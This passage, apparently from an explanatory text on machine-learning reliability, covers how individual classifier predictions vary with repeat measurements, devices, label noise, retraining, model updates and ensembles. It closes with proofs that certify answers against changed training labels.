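The answer changed for 21% of the women, but only 23 of them, or 2.5%, switched between normal and precancer. *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* calls this "extreme disagreement" and reports it separately. The distinction is useful if an indeterminate result leads to another examination. If the clinic treats indeterminate cases like precancer, the 67 and 56 women in the top left of the table also get different care depending on the photograph.

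Skin-lesion classifiers show similar instability even when they match dermatologists on standard tests. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) used photographs from a veterans' clinic to test a model that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles. The model gave conflicting answers for 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions with more than one photograph. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 23% for cervical images, because the photographs could differ in angle and magnification and some lesions may have had more than two.

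Young and colleagues then altered single photographs by rotating or mirroring them or by changing their brightness or contrast. This produced conflicting answers for 16 of 101 lesions from the same clinic. The test takes little effort and finds real faults, since these changes don't affect whether a lesion is malignant. But it found conflicts about half as often as real repeat photographs did, so it is a poor substitute for them. Averaging the scores over altered copies did not make the model better at ranking melanomas above moles. The study reports no flip rate for the averaged scores, so they may still have been more stable.

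### Errors that averaging cannot remove

Random errors in separate readings partly cancel when the readings are averaged. If the blood test in the example averages four readings per patient, the standard deviation of its error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the error rate falls from 18.6% to 16.6%. The flip rate between two such averages is 6.8%. Halving that flip rate to 3.4% takes four times as many readings, or 16 per patient.

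Systematic errors don't cancel, and repeat readings can't reveal them. Suppose a different instrument has no random error but always reads 0.5 too high. Two readings of the same patient then always agree, so the flip rate is zero. But the error rate is 18.8%, slightly higher than with the noisy instrument, and false alarms among healthy patients rise from 15.9% to 30.9%. About 12% of all patients get the answer 1 when an exact instrument would have given 0.

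A constant error does no harm if the training data came from the same instrument, because the classifier then learns a boundary at a reading of 1.5. The damage occurs when the offset changes after training. This can happen when a clinic buys another device or when a sensor drifts as it ages. Two readings taken a minute apart would miss both problems. To find them, developers have to measure the same objects on different devices, and at intervals measure a reference object whose true value they know. (A later section describes accidents in which faulty sensors played a part.)

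*Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* reports how often software assigned the same label to a skin lesion photographed with different phones. The labels agreed for 72.9% of lesions between an iPhone 6S and an iPhone 11, but for only 60.3% and 61.7% between each iPhone and a Samsung phone. Ordinary variation between photographs may explain much of the disagreement between the two iPhones. The additional 11 to 13 percentage points of disagreement with the Samsung phone suggest a device effect, which taking more pictures with the same phone would not remove.

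The phones differed much less in average performance. The AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the disease above a random case without it. For melanoma, it was at least 91.8% with every phone.

### Camera settings and weather

The physical set-up can also change the answers of general image classifiers. For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen about 202,000 times, with the lamps on or off and different camera settings. On the 1,000 test pictures, ResNet-50, a standard network, was 86.3% accurate with the original files and 32.2% accurate with photographs taken using the camera's automatic exposure, so at least 54% of its answers changed. With the best manual setting, its accuracy was 80.1%.

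The accuracy of DINOv2-g, a much larger network, fell only from 94.7% to 84.3% with automatic exposure. Better models therefore help, and so do better pictures. Some of the pictures that the network classified most accurately looked too bright to people, so the best settings were not always those a person would choose.

This kind of test can exaggerate the problem if the set-up is unrealistic. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) examined a follow-up benchmark that uses printed pictures instead of a screen. They reprinted 20 of its pictures and photographed them in four ways. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 models was between 53.9% and 87.6%, compared with 28.4% on the benchmark's own photographs of the same 20 pictures. Printing the pictures larger made the biggest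 difference.

Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the original benchmark was so much harder. The camera may have set its exposure for a large white page, leaving the small picture in the middle too dark. One method for choosing exposure settings had beaten automatic exposure by 20 points on the original benchmark, but it did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four of their set-ups. With only 20 pictures, the exact figures are uncertain, but differences this large mean that a flip rate from one laboratory may not apply elsewhere. The repeat measurements therefore need to be made with the equipment and distances that will be used with the classifier.

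Weather is harder to test because nobody can photograph the same street in identical traffic with and without fog. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five systems to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 driving pictures from clear days, then tested them on another dataset with fog, rain, snow and darkness. The standard detection score fell by up to 62.9% at night.

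Mahin and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the conditions, but the two datasets can also differ in cameras, roads and labelling. The study compares average scores on different scenes, so it gives no flip rate. *FogDrive* (2026) notes that the second dataset, ACDC, has matching clear-weather pictures. Testing on those as well would have helped to separate the effect of the weather from the other differences. *FogDrive* uses artificial fog because researchers can't set real weather to a chosen strength.

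### Artificial corruption tests

Many researchers distort stored pictures by computer instead of taking new ones. The best-known test, ImageNet-C (2019), applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. It showed that classifiers with high accuracy on clean pictures can still lose much of it on corrupted ones. Researchers still use ImageNet-C and have extended it with newer tests. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, evaluates a training method on ImageNet-C and two other sets, one with 10 further corruptions and one with 12 that imitate three-dimensional effects.

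The strongest corruptions can destroy the information a classifier needs. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's highest corruption level because the object is often no longer recognisable. A changed answer on such an image is weak evidence about stability, since the right response may be to give no answer.

Recent tests also suggest that a picture that looks worse is not necessarily harder to classify. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 133 combinations of distortion and strength. On a test of visual perception, severely darkening the images lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 points, whereas mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resizing and warping. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded distortions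 at full strength.

Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of mild distortions lowered the score on the same test by no more than one point. The average drop over all distortions would therefore look small even if one common processing step, such as resizing, caused most of the failures. The models were open ones with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the best systems of late 2026 may have different weaknesses. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that moderate degradation sometimes improves accuracy.

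These tests mostly measure accuracy. For decisions about single cases, developers should also count how many answers differ between the clean and distorted pictures. Artificial tests are best for finding distortions to test physically, since developers can try hundreds overnight.

### Training with added noise

One remedy is to add random noise to the training inputs, so that the model learns to give the same answer to slightly different versions of a case. Ford and colleagues found that this made networks tolerate more noise and increased the distance to the nearest error. Training on worst-case distortions also improved both, but had more effect on the distance to the nearest error and less on noise tolerance.

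In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, a task with known right answers. After training on 66 million computer-generated drawings, the network was 98.75% accurate. Of the drawings it got wrong, 53% were very close to the true boundary, where a tiny change to the curve would create or remove a crossing, compared with 6% of all drawings. But small deliberate changes to the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and these errors occurred even on easy drawings.

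Training with pixel noise made such attacks over 90% less effective, and the remaining errors were again mostly near the true boundary. The noise had removed avoidable errors. This result is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually favourable, with perfect labels, no class overlap and practically unlimited data.

Adding noise during training cannot remove instability that comes from the sensor. In the bell-curve example with equally common classes, this training leaves the boundary at 1, and 13.5% of patients still get conflicting answers from two noisy readings. Only a better instrument or more readings per patient would reduce that percentage while keeping the best boundary.

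Adding noise during training can also do harm if it doesn't match the conditions of use. Suppose one patient in ten is ill (class 1) and the readings are exact, so the best boundary is at 2.10. Training with added noise of standard deviation 0.5 moves it to 2.37, because the noise makes high readings seem more common among the many healthy patients. The total error rate rises only from 7.0% to 7.2%, but the share of ill patients that the classifier misses rises from 54% to 65%. If the clinic's readings had that much noise and the training data did not, 2.37 would be the right boundary. Developers should therefore add only the noise missing from the training data. If the training readings came from the same noisy sensor, adding its noise again counts it twice.

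Each noisy copy of a mislabelled case carries the same wrong label, so a model flexible enough to fit all the copies may learn a larger wrong region around that case. It makes sense to correct the labels before making the copies.

Artificial distortions may also prepare a model for the wrong changes. Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with two popular methods that distort pictures in many ways. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but accuracy on their real photographs of the screen fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. When they replaced half of the training pictures with photographs of the screen, accuracy on new photographs of the screen rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, with no loss on the original files. Combining both approaches gave the best result on ImageNet-C, 57.9%, but accuracy on the original files fell from 85.8% to 84.0%.

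## Finding the individual cases whose answer depends on chance

To find the patients whose answers depend on an annotator's mistake or on chance in training, developers have to change the labels, the training sample or the random starting point, retrain the model, and see which answers change. Measuring a patient again can't reveal this dependence, because the model stays the same.

A model that is accurate on average still needs this check. Suppose annotators in the bell-curve example record 20% of the ill patients as healthy. An analyst who knows this rate can correct the loss and move the boundary back to 1. The analyst can also calculate that one "healthy" label in six is wrong, but cannot tell from the rate which ones. If the model answers "ill" for a patient recorded as healthy, either the model or the label could be wrong, and even when they agree on "healthy", both could be wrong.

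Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, call this a "lottery of mistakes". They count an unforeseen mistake, or "regret", whenever the recorded label makes a wrong answer from the model look right or a right answer look wrong.

### Retraining on plausible labels

Their method imagines what the true labels might have been and trains a new model on each version.

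1. Specify a noise model, for example the share of each class that annotators mislabel.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to calculate the chance that each recorded label is wrong. If annotators miss a share a of class 1 and never mislabel class 0, and class 1 makes up a share π of all cases, the chance for a recorded 0 is aπ / (1 - π + aπ). With a at 20% and π at 50%, this is the one in six above.
3. Flip each recorded label with that chance. The result is one plausible set of true labels. Discard it if the share of flipped labels is more than 10% away from what the noise model predicts. If the model predicts 1,000 flips, only sets with about 900 to 1,100 are kept.
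4. Train a new model on the set, and repeat from step 3 until there are enough models.
5. Score each case by the share of runs in which the model's answer differs from the label the case had in that run.

Nagaraj and colleagues call the result "ambiguity", but other papers use that word for something else, so "mistake score" is clearer here.

This example uses five patients, A to E, with readings of 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.8 and 3. Only E is labeled "ill". Half of all patients are ill, and annotators miss a third of ill patients but never call a healthy one ill. Each "healthy" label therefore has a 25% chance of being wrong, so we expect one of the four to be wrong on average. To keep the example short, we accept only sets with exactly one wrong label, which leaves four equally likely possibilities. The learner is the simple program from the first section, which puts the boundary halfway between the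 two groups' average readings.

With the recorded labels, the boundary is at 1.95 and the model agrees with every label. Retraining gives a different picture:

| Patient assumed ill, besides E | New boundary | Patients the model calls ill | Patients it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.35 | C, D, E | A, C, D |
| B | 1.38 | C, D, E | B, C, D |
| C | 1.47 | D, E | C, D |
| D | 1.50 | D, E | none |

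The mistake score is 25% for A and B, 75% for C and D, and 0% for E. The model's answers for patients C and D are therefore worth rechecking, even though it has no visible errors.

The mistake score requires a recorded label, which a new patient usually doesn't have, so Nagaraj and colleagues use a simpler score for these patients, the share of retrained models that disagree with the original one. It is 100% for D, 50% for C and zero for the others.

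One weakness of the noise model is that it treats all four "healthy" labels as equally doubtful. If the readings follow the two bell curves, A's label has a 4% chance of being wrong and D's has a 62% chance. A noise model that varies with the features would account for this difference, but it requires good estimates of the posterior, which the developers were trying to learn.

### Results on five clinical datasets

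Nagaraj and colleagues tested the effect of label noise using five datasets with 3,456 to 62,916 patients. Most of the tasks were to predict whether a patient would die, either in intensive care or within some years of a diagnosis. They treated the existing labels as true and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive ones to negative. They then trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without loss correction. The table gives the results of logistic regression on the training patients in the "mortality" dataset.

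| Positive labels changed | True error, uncorrected | True error, corrected | Unforeseen mistakes, either way | "Susceptible" patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.0% | 2.2% | 52.2% |
| 20% | 23.2% | 19.1% | 9.8% | 59.8% |
| 40% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% | 69.5% |

At 40% noise, loss correction restored most of the lost average accuracy but did not change the number of unforeseen mistakes. This follows from how unforeseen mistakes are defined. With two classes, a recorded label is misleading about whether an answer is correct exactly when the label is wrong, whatever the answer is. The 19.5% is therefore the share of wrong labels, and no training method could have changed it.

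Correction did change the kind of mistake. From the error rates in the paper, one can work out that the uncorrected model gave 12.5% of patients an answer that looked right and was wrong, and another 7.0% an answer that looked wrong and was right. With correction, these shares were 4.0% and 15.5%. The first kind is far more dangerous if somebody is about to act on the answer, so correction helped individual patients more than the constant 19.5% suggests. (The paper reports this danger as "overreliance", with values of 17.3% and 5.8%. It defines overreliance as a share of all predictions, but the numbers only fit as a share of the predictions that look right.)

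The "susceptible" column counts every patient whose label has any chance of being wrong. The noise changed only positive labels, so the column includes everyone recorded as negative, which was about half of the patients even before any labels were changed. At 5% noise, a susceptible patient had only about a 4% chance of a wrong label. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of people and a test that misses 10% of those. By this measure 91% of people are susceptible, but a negative result is wrong for only 1.1% of them. A clinic could not send every susceptible person for a second examination.

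The scores themselves are more useful because they rank the cases. On a dataset of patients with cardiogenic shock (a failure of the heart to pump enough blood) with 40% label noise, dropping the 20% of training cases with the worst mistake scores reduced the error on correctly labelled test patients by 14.9% compared with a baseline. With 20% noise on the same data, using the scores to withhold 40% of the answers reduced the error among the rest by 6.6% compared with using the model's own probabilities to withhold the same number. The second result assumes that each new patient already has an easily obtained but unreliable label, which is realistic if there is a quick test and a slow one, but not in general.

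The disagreement score did well on a laboratory task without that assumption. Researchers wanted to choose experiments likely to find stretches of DNA that regulate genes. When the model skipped 20% of the candidates, choosing which ones to skip by disagreement rather than by predicted probability raised the share of successful experiments by 10.7%.

### What the scores depend on

The clinical tests favoured the method because the researchers had created the noise themselves and knew its pattern. Nagaraj and colleagues name the need for a correct noise model as the main limitation. In the bell-curve example, where 20% of class 1 is mislabelled, assuming a rate of 10% centres the retrained boundaries on 1.13, the same wrong place as with loss correction. With plenty of training data, practically every retrained model then classifies a patient at 1.06 as healthy, and this agreement misleadingly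 makes the prediction look safe.

The paper suggests assuming a higher noise rate to be conservative. That is reasonable for a rough list of doubtful cases, but it can mislead, because too high a rate moves the boundaries too far the other way. It would be safer to repeat the procedure with several rates from the range an audit supports and keep the worst score for each case.

Even a plausible noise model may be wrong. For the DNA experiments, the researchers used each experiment's p-value as the chance that a stretch of DNA with no effect would be labeled positive. But that chance depends on the significance threshold, not on the p-value of a single result.

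The mistake score also mixes label noise with class overlap. In the bell-curve example, an ill patient with a reading of 0.5 who is correctly recorded as ill scores close to 100%, because nearly every model predicts "healthy". If the same patient were wrongly recorded as healthy, the score would be only about 17%. This does little harm when the score is used to decide whether to trust an answer, since overlap is also a reason for doubt. But if developers used it to decide which labels to delete, they would remove many unusual patients who are correctly labelled, as with confident learning.

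### Cheaper ways to look for unstable answers

Often nobody knows the noise rates. Developers can still retrain the model in other ways, each of which leaves something untested:

| Probe | What changes between models | What the probe cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Starting weights, order of the data | Accidents of the sample, wrong labels |
| Resampled data | Which cases are in the training set | Systematic label errors |
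| Labels redrawn from the model's probabilities | The labels, as chance might have produced them | Mistakes the model has already learned |
| Search for equally accurate models | The model, within a limit on accuracy | How likely training is to produce such a model |

Retraining with new random seeds requires the least preparation. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. They trained 50 versions for each combination of dataset and network type, varying only the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which the 50 versions did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with one network type to 50% for breast ultrasound with another.

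The 50% makes the problem look worse than it is, because an image counts toward it even if only one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest. Two models picked at random would disagree about such an image only 4% of the time. Across the same ultrasound images, two random models gave different answers in 10.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for blood cells. A hospital can use this pairwise rate to estimate how many answers a single retraining would probably change, and the share of images with any disagreement to estimate how many patients could be affected at all.

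The number of retrained models matters for individual cases too. If one model in ten would give a patient the opposite answer, the chance that all the retrained models agree is 35% with ten models and 4% with 30.

It also matters which source of randomness a developer varies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). New starting weights often caused the most disagreement. Changing the data order or the dropout pattern tended to produce more models of nearly equal accuracy, but their answers were more alike. A developer who fixes the starting weights and shuffles only the data could miss much of the instability.

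Resampling the training cases adds variation that depends on which cases happen to be in the sample, and this can be large, as it was for the chemistry classifiers in the first section. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose varying the data and the training settings and reporting a "conflict ratio" for each person, which measures how much models of similar accuracy disagree about that person's case. They argue that the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. Retraining suits such a broad law because it works with almost any kind of model. But a low conflict ratio is evidence only that a prediction is stable, since models can agree on a wrong answer.

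The labels can also be redrawn without a noise model. *Observational Multiplicity* (George, Needell and Ustun, 2025) treats recorded outcomes as partly due to chance. If a borrower had a 30% risk of default and happened to repay, the record shows only the repayment. The method trains a model, uses its probabilities to draw a new outcome for every case, trains again on the new outcomes, and measures how much each case's predicted probability varies.

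For a group of n cases that share the same features and have nothing in common with the others, the variance under logistic regression is approximately

p(1 - p) / n

where p is the probability of class 1. With p at 50%, a group of 14 people has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, and a group of 1,400 has one of 1.3. Instability is therefore greatest for people near the boundary and for people who resemble few others in the data.

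Their more general formula applies to the bell-curve example. With 100 training patients, the estimated probability at x = 1.1 varies around 55% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and about a quarter of the retrained models answer 0. At x = 3, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and almost none of the models answer 0.

George and colleagues tested the method on data with simulated outcomes, so that they could calculate the true variation. The estimates were usually the right size, but for some cases they depended heavily on which outcomes happened to be drawn. On data from a bank's telephone marketing, the method usually underestimated the instability of the most unstable customers. The odd results came from small groups that included some of the people who most needed the method, with 14, 16 and 80 people in a dataset of about 41,000.

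They then applied it to 13 million American home loans. For 98% of the loans, the predicted risk of a missed payment varied with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, but for the most extreme loan the standard deviation was about 15 points. The average instability of such a model would look negligible, even though some borrowers' predictions depended largely on chance.

The method fails for a model that has memorised its labels. Such a model gives every training case a probability of 0 or 1, so the redrawn labels match the old ones and the estimated instability is zero. Developers should calculate each case's probability with a model that was not trained on that case's label.

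A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) separates two effects of redrawing the labels. The share of positive cases in a final group can change, or the questions can change and sort the cases into different groups. The distinction is useful because collecting more cases for an existing group addresses only the first effect.

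### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining finds only models that the usual procedure happens to produce. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) instead presents a systematic search for models that are nearly as accurate as a given model but give conflicting answers. The paper calls this conflict predictive multiplicity and measures it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose answer would change under at least one of the competing models. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose answers would change by switching to a single competing model.

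In the bell-curve example, every boundary between 0.71 and 1.29 has an error rate within one percentage point of the best. The 14.0% of cases that lie between those values are ambiguous. Moving the boundary from 1 to either end changes 7.0% of the answers, so that is the discrepancy. Marx and colleagues prove that

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the original model) + (permitted loss of accuracy)

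which gives 33% here. The bound is loose, but it shows why an accurate model leaves less room for conflict.

The conflict can be much worse with more features. Their illustration has 25 cases at each corner of a square, and each class occupies two opposite corners. No straight boundary can separate the classes. Four straight-line classifiers tie for the fewest errors, each getting the 25 cases at a different corner wrong. Any two of them therefore disagree about 50 of the 100 cases, and every case is misclassified by one of the four.

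On the COMPAS data, used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) found a linear model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite answer for 17% of people. The choice among models within that 1% margin could change the prediction for 44% of people. This result made the problem well known, but it came from a deliberate search for disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the number of good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap, and that the problem may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis suggests. A worst-case search through the possible training labels can find even more unstable predictions. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) found that 49.3% of income predictions could change if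 1% of the labels were wrong in the most damaging places.

With a small test set, a model may count as "equally accurate" because a statistical test finds no significant difference, even though the model is worse. Some of the ultrasound networks that Lockfisch and colleagues compared differed in accuracy by as much as 16 percentage points, but with only 156 test images, the main test found no significant difference between them. A stricter test, which compares models image by image, found that for one network on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other versions were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

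### Changes between model versions

When a company replaces its model with a newer version, the answer changes for some cases, and the share that change is called churn. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 91% could change anywhere from 1% to 19% of the answers. Churn is 1% if the new version only corrects old errors, and 19% if it corrects all the old errors (10% of cases) but makes new ones on another 9%.

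Some changed decisions correct errors. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) focuses on negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases. The gain in accuracy is the share of all cases that the new version corrects minus this rate. Switching between the equally accurate boundaries at 0.8 and 1.2 from the first section gives a negative flip rate of 4.8%.

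Counting churn requires no labels, but sorting the changes into good and bad requires correct ones. If a test label is wrong, a new version that corrects the answer appears to have made a mistake.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether developers could predict which answers an update would change. On three datasets about income, credit and mortgages, they trained several versions of the current model with different random seeds and marked the cases on which those versions disagreed. They then trained a model on more data. When the update added 5% of the data, an ordinary neural network changed 0.7% to 2.9% of its answers, and 73% to 85% of the changed cases had already been marked. When the update doubled the data, the network changed 4.2% to 5.8% of its answers, and only 47% to 68% of those cases had been marked.

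A network designed to estimate its own uncertainty caught 81% to 91% of the changes in the small update. But its versions gave different answers in 10% to 14% of all cases, compared with 2% to 5% for the ordinary network, so part of its success came from flagging more cases. For the large update, its results were no more consistent, ranging from 44% to 67%. Comparing seeds is an easy way to find some unstable answers, but an answer that is the same across seeds can still change when new data arrive.

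### What averaging many models cures

The usual remedy for unstable answers is an ensemble, a group of models whose scores or votes are combined. As with repeated sensor readings, averaging reduces the random differences but leaves any error that the models share. The simple program from the first section, with 50 training patients from each class, shows both effects for a patient at x = 1.1, where the best answer is 1:

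| Training labels | Single models that answer 0 | Averages of 25 models that answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 16% | practically none |
| 20% of class 1 labelled 0 | 72% | 99.8% |

Averaging the boundaries of 25 models makes the right answer almost certain with correct labels, but it makes the wrong answer almost certain with the wrong labels, because the boundaries then scatter around 1.17. The combined answer also no longer shows that 28% of the single models still answered 1, which was a useful warning.

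The table also assumes that each of the 25 models is trained on its own sample of patients. Developers usually have one training set and vary only the seed. Averaging then removes the effect of the seed but not the effect of which patients happened to be in the training set, so an ensemble trained next year on new patients may still disagree with this year's.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested ensembles that answer only if all ten members agree and otherwise pass the case to a person. They compared these ensembles in pairs. With one of the networks on retinal scans, the second ensemble gave the same answer in 97.0% of the cases the first one answered, compared with 95.3% for single models. The gain may be larger, because cases where the second ensemble withheld its answer did not count as agreement. On breast ultrasound, with only 546 training images, the share fell for two of the four networks,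 in one case from 90.0% to 87.9%.

Better models can also reduce the disagreement. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small network with a larger one, accuracy on ultrasound images rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 versions agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate and barely more stable, but some images still changed from stable to unstable, or the reverse. A hospital that upgrades its model would therefore have to repeat the test for each case.

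All the models gave the same wrong answer on some of the X-rays, so even full agreement in an ensemble does not guarantee a correct answer. The training labels came from CheXpert, one of the two collections in which experts had rejected more than 40% of the labels they reviewed. Systematic label errors are a plausible cause of the shared mistakes, although Lockfisch and colleagues did not test for this. Training more models with different random seeds would not have exposed these cases. To find them, somebody would have had to relabel a sample of the images on which the models agreed.

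## Proving that an answer cannot change within a stated amount of noise

A certificate is a proof that one answer cannot change under any distortion up to a stated size, including distortions nobody has tested. Retraining alone can't practically establish this. Developers may retrain a model on 100 plausible versions of the labels and get the same answer for a patient every time, but another version could still change it. There are too many versions to try them all. With 1,000 training cases, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten wrong labels.

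Testing a classifier on distorted inputs does not prove that other distortions of the same size would leave its answer unchanged. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that without a certificate, one can usually say only that a particular attack failed to change the answer. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had passed such tests.

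In the bell-curve example, a certificate for inputs is easy to calculate. The boundary is at 1, so no sensor error smaller than 2 can change the answer for a patient at x = 3. For complex models, exact methods determine whether any distortion of a given size changes the answer. Conservative methods either prove that none does or are inconclusive, so an answer they fail to certify may still be stable.

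Most certificates for labels were designed to protect against attackers who choose which labels to change. They also cover accidental errors, because correcting the wrong labels is one of the possible changes. If an answer is certified for changes to up to 1% of the labels, and at most 1% are wrong, training on the correct labels would have given the same answer.

### Votes from separate parts of the training data

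In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) certify answers by limiting each label's influence. They sort the training images without using the labels, distribute them among k separate parts, and train one model on each part. Each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins, with ties going to the lower-numbered class. A changed label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

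Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15. Each changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up, so it narrows the lead of 20 by two. After ten changes the vote is 25 to 25. If the winner has the lower class number, it also wins the tie, and the answer is certified for ten changed labels. If the runner-up has the lower number, the tenth change reverses the answer, and the certificate covers only nine. In general,

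certified changes = (winner's votes - runner-up's votes - t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the smallest result over all the rival classes counts.

The proof works only if the same data always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the training cases and the random seeds. The certificate therefore does not cover retraining with different seeds.

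More parts allow larger certificates, because k votes can never certify more than k/2 changes, but each model then has fewer labels to learn from. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training labels, the results were as follows:

| Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changed labels for which half of all test answers are correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

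With 1,000 models, each had only 50 labels but was right 75.8% of the time on its own. They did this well because they shared features that another network had learned from all the images without using the labels. A more general version also covers training images that someone adds, removes or alters, but it can't use shared features this way. With 50 models, its accuracy fell to 70.2%, and half of its answers were certified against only nine additions or removals.

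*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes several variants. In one, bagging, the models learn from random samples that can overlap, and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

### Random label flips and linear models

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, base their certificate on what would happen if every training label were flipped at random with probability q. The classifier gives the answer that most of the resulting models would give. If a share p of them would agree on it, then with two classes the answer cannot change as long as the number of changed labels is at most

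ln(4p(1-p)) / (2(1-2q) ln(q/(1-q)))

With q at 30% and p at 99%, this certifies the answer against four changed labels. Raising p to 99.9999% increases that to only 18. A tighter bound roughly doubles these numbers but takes longer to compute. Certifying an answer against hundreds of changed labels would require a p so close to 1 that no practical number of retrained models could establish it. Sampling plausible labels can show how often an answer changes, but it can't prove that the answer will stay the same within a stated amount of noise.

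Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using linear classifiers fitted by least squares. The score of a new case is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and a formula gives an upper bound on the probability that random label flips move it across the threshold. On CIFAR-10, half of the test answers were correct and certified to stay the same with 175 training labels changed. With 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, 81.3% were correct and certified for 23 changed labels. An attack that changed the same number of labels could reverse more than 99% of an undefended model's answers.

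Meyer and colleagues use the same weighted sum without random flips. They calculate how far each label change would move the score towards the threshold and make the changes with the largest effect first. This method is exact because the effects add up. For example, suppose a score is 0.30 above the threshold and the four changes with the largest effect would lower it by 0.12, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. Any three changes would lower it by at most 0.28, so the answer is certified for three changes. All four together would lower it by 0.33 and reverse the answer.

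The shares of answers that it certified, whether right or wrong, fell quickly as the permitted number of errors rose:

| Labels that may be wrong | Home loan decisions | Income above $50,000 | Handwritten 1 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.9% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 84.4% |
| 3% | 16.2% | 12.1% | 38.8% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

The audits of test sets described earlier found an average error rate of 3.3%. If training labels have about the same error rate, few answers on the first two datasets could be certified. But the certification figures assume that the errors fall in the worst possible places for each case, which ordinary mistakes rarely do.

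An audit that shows where the errors are can make it possible to certify many more answers. When Meyer and colleagues allowed any 12% of the income labels to be wrong, they could not certify any answers. When they allowed errors only among White people recorded as having high incomes, they could certify more than 60% of the answers, although White people made up over 80% of the data. The proof covers only the errors it allows for, so the assumption about where they occur has to be correct.

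Meyer and colleagues also offer a faster method, which calculates a range for each of the model's weights once and uses those ranges for every case. It checked 10,000 income predictions in 31 seconds instead of 384. But the ranges include combinations of weights that no set of labels could produce, so it can certify fewer answers. In one comparison with 2% of labels wrong, the exact method certified about 80% of the answers and the fast one none.

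### Exact certificates for neural networks

Changing a label in a neural network's training data can affect every later training step, so the effects of several changes do not simply add up. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues derived the first exact certificates for this problem in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). An extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine that compares cases by a fixed measure of similarity. This lets them write the training and the choice of wrong labels as a single optimisation problem and solve it without approximation.

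The computing time grows so fast with the number of labelled cases that the method can handle only a few hundred. Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it mainly on networks that classify linked items, such as research papers that cite each other, because these can learn from very few labels. In one test, the networks sorted papers into two classes after training on 20 labelled papers. When one of those 20 labels (5%) could change, the share of answers that were both correct and certified ranged from 79.1% for the best design to 22.7% for a network that ignored the links.

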